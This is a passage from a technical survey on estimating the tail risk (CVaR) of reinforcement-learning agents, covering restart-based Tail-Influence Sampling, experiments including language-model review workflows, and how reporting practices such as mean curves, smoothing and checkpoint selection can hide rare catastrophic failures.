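Importance sampling still runs whole episodes. Many simulators can also be placed in any chosen state, so the evaluator can sample a single transition from there. Bourigault and colleagues designed Tail-Influence Sampling for such simulators when the number of states and actions is limited. Each state-action pair has a transition law, which is the joint distribution of the next reward and the next state. The evaluator samples each law separately and combines the fitted laws into a model of the whole episode. It then uses the model to calculate the fixed policy's return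 distribution and, from that, its CVaR. The evaluator doesn't need rollouts to reach the dangerous states, and it doesn't use importance weights.

The evaluator must still decide how to divide a budget of $N$ samples among the laws. Suppose that, in the icy-road example, the simulator generates the weather and the evaluator does not know the probability of ice. There are then two uncertain laws, one for the weather and one for crossing an icy bridge. If ice has probability $a$ and a crash on ice has probability $b$, SHORTCUT's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 − 10,000$ab$. At $a$ = 0.01 and $b$ = 0.1, an error in $a$ is multiplied by 10,000$b$ = 1,000, and an error in $b$ by 10,000$a$ = 100. The standard deviation of a single sample is 0.0995 for the weather and 0.3 for the bridge. Each law's influence on CVaR is its multiplier times its standard deviation, which is 99.5 for the weather and 30 for the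 bridge.

If law $g$ has influence $\sigma_g$ and receives a share $w_g$ of the budget, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g} ,$$

which is smallest when the shares are proportional to the influences.

| Division of 10,000 samples | Weather | Icy bridge | Standard error of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| By how often complete rollouts visit each law | 99% | 1% | 3.2 |
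| Equal | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| In proportion to influence | 77% | 23% | 1.3 |

The estimate in the first row is as imprecise as one from complete rollouts, which reach the icy bridge once in 100 trips. Reducing that error to 1.3 with the samples divided the same way would take six times as many samples. Restarts help because the evaluator can split the one-in-a-thousand crash into two more common events and study them separately: reaching the bridge, which happens once in 100 trips, and crashing there, which happens one time in ten. If the crash were a single one-in-a-thousand transition from the starting state, restarts would have no advantage over complete rollouts.

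### How Tail-Influence Sampling finds the influences

In practice, the influences depend on the very probabilities that the evaluator wants to learn. Tail-Influence Sampling therefore works in stages:

1. In a pilot, it draws the same number of samples from every law and fits a provisional model.
2. It uses the model to find the VaR and to calculate how much each pilot sample would move the CVaR estimate. If the agent can return to the same state at several steps, it adds up the effects at all of them.
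3. The standard deviation of these effects is the law's score.
4. It divides most of the remaining budget in proportion to the scores and spreads a small share evenly over all the laws.
5. It computes the final CVaR from the new samples only.

A small pilot may miss a rare but important outcome, in which case the law's score is zero and it receives almost no further samples. An "anchored" version guards against this by averaging the score-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each state and action. Its error is at most about twice that of the better of the two divisions. For the icy bridge, this version gives the weather 88% of the samples and the bridge 12%, and the squared error is only 12% above the minimum.

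Bourigault and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the basic version does as well as if it had known the influences from the start, and the anchored version has at most twice the minimum squared error. The proof assumes a fixed problem, so it does not cover events that become rarer as the budget grows.

### Results on CliffWalking and inventory

CliffWalking is a small grid in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff on slippery ground. Each move goes in the intended direction or to either side with equal probability. A fall costs 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. Bourigault and colleagues evaluated a policy that walks right along the edge for 20 steps, with 149 transition laws, α = 0.1 and an average of 400 samples per law:

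| Method | Mean squared error (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Tail-Influence Sampling | 1.9 |
| Division by influence on the mean return | 2.3 |
| Division by visits | 3.2 |
| Complete rollouts | 8.0 |
| Equal division | 217 |

Tail-Influence Sampling has a squared error 76% lower than complete rollouts and 41% lower than the visit-based division, even though its budget includes the pilot. Its typical error is therefore about half that of complete rollouts. Much of the gain comes from reusing samples, because a state's transition law is the same at every step and one sample therefore improves the model at every step.

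This experiment did not test rare failures, because the policy's CVaR, converted back to ordinary points, is about −813, which corresponds to eight falls in 20 steps. The method took about twelve times as much computing time as complete rollouts with the same number of samples. On a grid this small, an evaluator could use that time to run many more rollouts and get a smaller error. The method makes sense when each sample takes a lot of time or money to collect.

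The inventory family, with disruption probabilities from 0.01 to 0.12, is closer to the case of interest. Tail-Influence Sampling had lower errors than both complete rollouts and the visit-based division in all 18 settings. Its median squared error was 0.61 times that of equal division, compared with 2.56 times for complete rollouts.

### Results on language-model workflows

Sampling is expensive when each sample is a call to a large language model. Bourigault and colleagues had six models answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then review their own answers, with up to six calls per question. Each call produced an answer and a confidence level. The prompt for the next review contained only the question, this pair and an instruction, so the evaluator could start from any of the 90 possible pairs without making the earlier calls.

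With six calls and 400 samples per prompt, the basic version had 1.38 and 1.77 times the squared error of equal division for two of the six models. The pilots had missed rare but influential responses. Bourigault and colleagues developed the anchored version after seeing such failures. It reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.09 times that of equal division and was the best practical method for five of the six models. Complete rollouts did nearly as well, with 0.06 to 0.13 times the error of equal division.

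They then tested the design, without further changes, on new questions about financial reports, where a model chose among eight candidate solutions and reviewed its choice twice. For Phi-4-mini, the anchored version's squared error was 12% to 32% below that of complete rollouts at the two larger budgets. For Qwen3-4B, complete rollouts and the visit-based division did better than the anchored version. With six calls instead of three, the anchored version's error for Phi-4-mini was 36% to 71% below that of complete rollouts.

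On the financial questions, Bourigault and colleagues also tried replacing the tail score with a score for influence on the mean return, and the results were as good or better. By Proposition 2, CVaR moves with the mean when failures are rarer than α, which explains this result. On the multiple-choice questions, where failures were more common, the tail score usually helped. Bourigault and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets of scores after the pilot and using the tail score only if the two sets differ enough. This rule picked the better division, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 settings.

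All of these workflows used recorded response probabilities instead of live calls, and the models could return only an answer and a confidence level. An agent with a long conversation history has far too many states for this approach, unless a short summary can replace that history without changing the agent's behaviour.

### When the pilot does not pay

A simpler experiment shows how much the error depends on the pilot. Bourigault and colleagues built a one-step problem with ten transition laws and varied how influence on CVaR was distributed among them. The table gives squared errors relative to equal division.

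| Influence on CVaR | Samples per law | Tail-Influence Sampling | Anchored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one law | 100 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| All in one law | 400 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Evenly spread | 100 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Evenly spread | 400 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

When the influence is evenly spread, equal division is already optimal and the pilot can only make the estimate worse. It uses 40% of the smaller budget and 25% of the larger one. More importantly, each law produces a bad outcome with probability 0.01, and the pilot misses a given law's bad outcome 67% of the time with the smaller budget and 36% with the larger one. That law then looks harmless and gets few of the remaining samples.

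This happens more often when the bad outcome is rarer. A pilot of 100 samples misses a one-in-a-thousand transition 90% of the time. The anchored version is therefore safer for rare disasters, although visit frequencies help little if the policy also seldom visits the state where the disaster begins.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the evaluator must control | What else it needs | When it fails |
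|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Nothing | Many rollouts | The budget is too small to include a failure |
| Importance sampling of starting conditions | How each episode starts | The conditions' natural distribution and a predictor of danger | The agent fails where the predictor sees no risk |
| Importance sampling during the episode | Random events at each step | The events' natural probabilities and a predictor of danger | As above, or the step weights multiply to extreme values |
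| Tail-Influence Sampling | Restarts from any state | A small set of states and a pilot | The pilot misses an influential outcome |

Importance sampling is easy when a benchmark's designer has programmed the hazard, because the hazard's natural probability is known. In the version of the Guarded Maze with a guard in 0.05% of episodes, plain Monte Carlo produces, on average, one encounter with a guard in 2,000 crossings of the guarded zone. If the evaluator puts a guard in half of the episodes and gives each of those episodes a weight of 0.001, 1,000 crossings produce about 500 encounters. In the driving task of Greenberg and colleagues, the evaluator would have to make the car ahead brake hard more often and multiply the weights of that car's 20 decisions in each episode.

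On a public road, the evaluator can choose routes and times of day but can't control other drivers or return the car to the moment before a near miss. Where neither control nor restarts are available, the evaluator can only use plain Monte Carlo, which needs the full number of rollouts.

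## How published results can hide tail failures

An evaluator can run enough rollouts on a suitable environment and still publish a result from which readers can't tell that the agent fails catastrophically. Most of the practices that cause this are standard, and several are sensible ways to compare average performance. To see how these practices affect a reader's conclusion, suppose a researcher trains two algorithms five times each. Every run of the first algorithm learns SHORTCUT, and every run of the second learns DETOUR.

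### Mean-return curves

The usual figure in a reinforcement-learning paper plots mean return against the number of training steps. At regular intervals, the researcher tests each run's current policy on a few rollouts and averages the returns. A shaded band shows the standard error across runs.

Suppose each point uses ten rollouts from each of the five runs, and both algorithms have finished learning. At 95% of the points, none of the 50 SHORTCUT rollouts crashes. The SHORTCUT curve is at 10 there, which is 2 higher than DETOUR's, and its band has zero width. At most of the other points, one run has a single crash. That run's average falls to −90, the curve drops to −10, and the band stretches from −30 to 10. On a curve with 100 points, a reader sees about five such dips and will probably attribute them to unstable training.

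More rollouts per point would not correct this impression. The SHORTCUT curve would settle at 9, still above DETOUR's 8, and the band would shrink to nothing because all five policies have the same mean. The band measures how much the runs differ, so it does not show a risk that they all share.

A mean can conceal common failures too. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, tested agents on a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and plays six rounds, winning each bet with probability 0.8. Staking everything every time maximises the expected result, but it finishes with 1,024 tokens in 26% of games and with nothing in the other 74%. Its average is 268 tokens, against 16 for an agent that never bets, so it would look far better on a curve of mean results. Mead and colleagues kept the familiar learning-curve format but plotted CVaR at α = 0.2 against the number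 of environment steps. On that curve, the all-in policy scores as a total loss.

### Smoothing

Learning curves are jagged, so researchers often smooth them by replacing each point with the average of its neighbours. With a window of 20 points, the dip from 10 to −10 becomes a stretch of 20 points at 9. The smoothed SHORTCUT curve goes below DETOUR's only if at least three crashes occur in the same window of 1,000 rollouts, which happens in about 8% of windows.

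The smoothed curve estimates the mean better, but smoothing reduces the dips, which were the only visible sign of the crashes, to a difference of one point. It also combines returns from different stages of training, so the returns of a policy that has recently started to crash are averaged with those of safer, earlier versions. A researcher who wants a smooth curve can also plot the lowest single return in each window as a separate dot, and for SHORTCUT many of those dots would be at −990.

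### Medians and the interquartile mean

SHORTCUT's median return is 10, and it would still be 10 if the policy crashed in 49% of its episodes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends comparing algorithms on a benchmark by the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after discarding the lowest 25% and the highest 25%. Each score is usually one training run's average over rollouts, 100 in the paper's Atari case study. One crash in 100 rollouts lowers a SHORTCUT run's score from 10 to 0, and trimming then removes that run. With ten runs, the researcher drops the two lowest and the two highest scores, and the interquartile mean is exactly 10 in 94% of experiments.

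Trimming also removes bad training runs. In the earlier example of ten runs, where nine policies had a mean return of 0 and the tenth had −290, the interquartile mean is 0. On a benchmark with many tasks, the interquartile mean pools the scores from all tasks, so an agent could fail in every run on six of 26 Atari games without any of those scores entering the average.

Researchers commonly have three to ten runs per task, and one game with an enormous score can dominate the mean. The interquartile mean avoids that problem and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. A tail evaluation, however, has to measure the low outliers, which the interquartile mean discards.

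The same paper recommends two other summaries. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Computed from individual returns with a target of 10, it is 1 point for SHORTCUT and 2 for DETOUR. It favours SHORTCUT because a point lost in a crash counts the same as a point lost on a slow trip. A performance profile plots the share of scores above each level, so readers can find any percentile. Profiles suit tail work if the researcher draws them from individual returns instead of run averages. The scale of the axis also matters, because on an ordinary scale readers could not tell SHORTCUT's 99.9% from 100%.

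### A CVaR without its details

Papers that do report CVaR often omit the number of rollouts, which readers need to judge whether an agent is safe or the sample was too small to include a crash. If a paper reports a CVaR of 10 for SHORTCUT at α = 0.1, the figure could easily come from 20 rollouts, since 98% of samples that size contain no crash. It would be very unlikely to come from 100,000 rollouts.

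Readers also need to know the unit in which the amount of evaluation is reported. Armengol Urpí and colleagues evaluated their car policies for "1000 interactions". If an interaction is an episode, the worst tenth contains 100 episodes. If it is a time step, the fastest policy, which reaches the goal in 24 steps, completes about 42 episodes, and the worst tenth contains four.

Even α can be ambiguous, because some authors use it for the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged and others for the remainder. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduce CVaR as the average over the worst α-fraction of costs, but their later formulas average over the worst 1 − α. At α = 0.1, SHORTCUT averages 0 over the worst tenth of its returns and 8.9 over the worst nine-tenths, so it ranks below DETOUR's 8 under the first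 convention and above it under the second.

Many papers also rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Suppose a random policy crashes on half its trips and has a mean return of −490, while the expert's is 10. DETOUR's CVaR then becomes 99.6 and SHORTCUT's becomes 98. In their tables, Rigter and colleagues highlight every result within 10% of the best, which would include both policies. But they also report the raw returns that correspond to 0 and 100, so readers can undo the scaling.

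### What the plus-or-minus sign covers

The figure after a ± sign is usually the standard deviation across training runs, not a confidence interval. Taking it into account can change which result deserves attention.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) includes a task in which agents divide money among US shares, gold and cash. The agents were trained on market data for 2005 to 2020 and tested on data for 2021 to 2024. On a rescaled measure, the agent trained purely on CVaR had a test CVaR at α = 0.2 of 33.2 ± 40.6 over five seeds, compared with 0.8 ± 2.2 for the risk-neutral agent. The paper cites the 33.2, the highest figure in the table, as evidence that the method works. But if the scores are roughly normal across seeds, the 95% interval for their average runs from −17 to 84. The evidence is much stronger for another version, which gave the mean a weight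 of one fifth. It scored slightly lower, at 30.7 ± 15.9, but its interval runs from 11 to 50.

The paper's other columns show the same thing. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall in the portfolio's value from a peak, was 24.5% for the agent trained purely on CVaR, 24.3% for the risk-neutral agent, and 15.3% for the mixed version. Readers can notice this only because the paper reports several measures with their standard deviations.

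A standard deviation across seeds also doesn't reflect how little market history the test period covers. Each episode lasts 63 trading days from a random starting date, so four years contain only about 16 episodes that do not overlap. The worst fifth of them is about three episodes, or nine months of market history. An evaluator who drew 10,000 starting dates would still be averaging over the same few bad quarters.

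### Keeping the checkpoint with the best CVaR

A checkpoint is a version of the agent saved during training. The last one is not always the best, so researchers often test many and keep the one with the highest estimated CVaR. If they then publish that estimate, it will be too high on average, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually high partly by chance.

Take a policy that crashes on 2% of its trips, for a return of −990, and otherwise returns 10. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −190. Suppose training has settled down, so that every checkpoint is equally good, and the researcher tests each one with 100 rollouts. A checkpoint with $K$ crashes gets an estimate of 10 − 100$K$ as long as $K$ is at most 10, and the winner is the checkpoint with the fewest crashes. For $v$ checkpoints, the expected number of crashes for the winner is

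$$\mathbb{E}[\min K] = \sum_{j\ge 1} \Pr(K \ge j)^{v} ,$$

because the minimum is at least $j$ only if all $v$ checkpoints have at least $j$ crashes. Here $K$ follows the binomial distribution for 100 trials at 2%.

| Checkpoints tested | Average of the winning estimate | Chance that the winner had no crash | Average estimate from 100 fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −190 | 13% | −190 |
| 5 | −47 | 51% | −190 |
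| 10 | −15 | 76% | −190 |
| 20 | 4 | 94% | −190 |
| 50 | 10 | 99.9% | −190 |

With 20 checkpoints, the researcher will most likely publish a CVaR of 10, better than DETOUR's 8, for a policy that crashes once in 50 trips. Running 100 new rollouts of the winning checkpoint removes the bias, because lucky results in the first rollouts don't affect the new ones, but the new estimate still has a standard error of 140 points.

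Selecting a checkpoint can be worthwhile when checkpoints differ in how often they crash. A checkpoint that crashes on 10% of rollouts has almost no chance of completing 100 rollouts without a crash, while one that crashes on 2% has a 13% chance. With only 20 rollouts per checkpoint, those chances rise to 12% and 67%, so among many checkpoints, several bad ones will tie with the good ones at a perfect score. If a bad one is selected, evaluating it on fresh rollouts will correct its published crash rate, but it will still be the checkpoint that was chosen over better ones.

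*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* shows how large the effect can be, even for average scores. Some Atari papers had published the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When the paper's researchers scored an agent called DER the same way as a rival agent, CURL, had been scored, DER scored far above CURL's published result. CURL had ranked higher in the literature, but when both agents were scored under the same protocol, the evidence strongly favoured DER.

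Searching over settings has the same effect as searching over checkpoints, and it favours methods with more settings to try. Rigter and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance in the environment itself, measured by CVaR on the stochastic tasks. They tried six combinations of settings for their own method, 1R2R, four for the risk-neutral RAMBO, and one for TD3+BC.

One of their Hopper datasets shows how large this advantage could be. 1R2R scored 43.9 there, with a standard deviation of 11.7 over five seeds, so the standard error of its mean is about 5.2. If the six combinations were equally good and the published score came from the same runs used to choose the best one, that score would be about 6.6 points too high. RAMBO's would be about 2.6 points too high. Selection could then account for four points of 1R2R's 8.8-point lead.

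### Four protocols compared

The table's last column gives the failure rate at which a single policy's rollouts have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, calculated with the exact version of the rule of three.

| Experiment | Rollouts per policy | α | Rollouts in the tail | Runs | Checkpoint rule | Spread or interval | Rarest failure likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
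| Armengol Urpí and colleagues, robots (2021) | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Best CVaR in checks of 20 rollouts, then a new evaluation | Standard deviation | 3% |
| Rigter and colleagues, robots (2022) | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Average over the last 10 checkpoints | Standard deviation | 14% |
| Rigter and colleagues, HIV and currency (2022) | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | Average over the last 10 checkpoints | Standard deviation | 1.5% |
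| *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, trading (2025) | 10,000 | 0.1 to 1 | 1,000 or more | 5 | Not given with the result | Standard deviation | 0.03% |

Armengol Urpí and colleagues checked their policies every 100 or 500 training updates, depending on the robot. At each check, they estimated CVaR from the worst two of 20 episodes, so the choice of checkpoint was very noisy. But they evaluated the chosen policy again on 100 episodes for their table, which is the right way to correct for selection bias.

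If all five runs had learned SHORTCUT, there would still be a 61% chance of no crash in the final 500 rollouts. The table would then show a CVaR of 10 ± 0. If one rollout crashed, it would show −10 ± 45, and a reader might well blame one bad training run for a risk that all five policies share.

Rigter and colleagues averaged results over the last ten checkpoints instead of selecting one. Their robot experiments used 1,000 rollouts in total per method and dataset, so a test of five SHORTCUT policies would have a 37% chance of showing no crash. They computed CVaR from 20 episodes at a time, and averaging those estimates does not remove the small-batch bias. For BUMPY, whose true CVaR is −0.8, the expected average of the worst two of 20 episodes is 1.6, and adding checkpoints or seeds would not lower it. With 200 episodes at a time, as in their HIV and currency experiments, the expected estimate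 is about −0.3.

They also plotted the full distribution of returns, pooling 10,000 episodes per method for HIV treatment. The currency plot shows RAMBO's long tail of poor returns. The HIV plot for 1R2R without its risk-averse part has several separate peaks because some training runs failed. A reader who saw only a table with one mean and one CVaR could not tell failed runs from bad luck within a run.

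### What has improved

Some newer experiments use many more rollouts, and some report failures directly. The trading task used 10,000 rollouts, 100 times as many as Armengol Urpí and colleagues used for their robots, and each tail in Bates and colleagues' cyber-defence tests (2026) contained 50 episodes. He and colleagues (2026) gave intervals for their robot-arm failure rates, and Trinh and colleagues (2026) counted catastrophes.

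*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* plots its trading results as each agent's CVaR at levels from 0.1 to 1. An agent trained on static CVaR and one trained on dynamic CVaR had similar scores at the target level of 0.2, but the plot shows that the static agent had a better mean. A table with only the target level would have made them look equivalent.

Mead and colleagues chose environments in which the best policy for CVaR clearly differs from the best policy for the mean. Their baselines discard most of the episodes they collect, so they can either use fewer episodes per update or make fewer updates. Mead and colleagues compared their method with whichever option worked better.

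McCarthy and colleagues study agents that maximise reward while keeping the tail of a separate cost below a limit. In their version of the Guarded Maze, when the guard was rare enough, an existing risk-averse agent took neither the short path nor the long one and never reached the goal. A reader who saw only its worst-case cost could have mistaken it for a very safe agent. Readers can see the failure because McCarthy and colleagues report which route each agent took.

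The way papers express uncertainty has changed less. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* still uses five seeds and a standard deviation, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues did in 2021. Jeong and Hong (2026) tested for significance but did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Larger samples also don't always lead to reports on rarer events. The trading plot stops at α = 0.1, where SHORTCUT's crashes would make up 1% of the tail. The same 10,000 rollouts could have extended the plot down to α = 0.001, with ten rollouts in the tail. The trading simulator also takes very little compute to run, so its large sample doesn't show that researchers have become more careful where rollouts are harder to obtain.

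### When a mean curve is enough

Researchers have reasonable arguments for publishing only mean curves. The curves take little extra computation because the test rollouts already exist. Most earlier papers report means, so readers can compare new results with old ones. Means are also less noisy than CVaR estimates, at least for ordinary variation in returns.

These arguments are sufficient if the paper's claim is about average performance or learning speed. They also hold where the mean and CVaR must rank agents the same way. This happens, for example, in deterministic environments with a fixed start, or in tasks where every agent normally earns the maximum return and fails with probability below α.

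The argument about noise does not apply to rare disasters, which a small sample will usually miss whichever statistic the researcher computes from it.

The defence fails completely when avoiding disaster lowers ordinary returns. Even a perfectly estimated mean then ranks the more dangerous agent higher, as with SHORTCUT. Calling an agent safe or risk-averse is a claim about the tail, and a mean curve is not evidence for it. Printing the mean curve next to the tail results still lets readers compare the agent with earlier work.

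### A reporting standard

A paper that makes a claim about the tail should state:

- how it defines the return, including any discounting, rescaling or added reward terms;
- the tail level α, with the words "worst fraction", and whether the researchers fixed it before testing;
- the number of training runs, the number of independent rollouts per policy and the number of those in the tail;
- which checkpoint it evaluates, how many checkpoints and settings each agent had to choose from, and whether the final rollouts were fresh;
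- the mean and CVaR of every run, with an interval for the average and a note on whether it covers variation between runs, between rollouts or both;
- the number of catastrophic events for each policy, with a definition of the event and an interval for its rate.

These items fit in a short table and a paragraph. The paper should also include a plot of the lower quantiles. The researcher sorts a policy's $n$ returns from worst to best and plots the $i$-th return against $i/n$, with a logarithmic scale for $i/n$. Suppose 10,000 rollouts of SHORTCUT include ten crashes. On an ordinary scale, the crashes would take up a thousandth of the plot's width, too little to notice. On a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, they take up a quarter. SHORTCUT's line starts at −990 and jumps to 10 at 0.001, while DETOUR's line is flat at 8. If there are several runs, each should have its own line so that one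 bad policy stands out.

The event counts for the same test would be 10 crashes in 10,000 rollouts for SHORTCUT and no crashes in 10,000 rollouts for DETOUR. SHORTCUT's crash rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and DETOUR's would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the results listed only "no crashes" for DETOUR, without the number of rollouts, readers couldn't calculate that upper bound.

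Finally, the paper should state the rarest failure that its test could reliably detect. For 10,000 plain rollouts of one policy, it could say, "This test had a 95% chance of revealing any failure that occurs in at least 3 of every 10,000 episodes, but it could easily have missed rarer ones." If the 10,000 rollouts come from ten policies with 1,000 each, the paper should give the figure for a single policy, which is 3 in 1,000.
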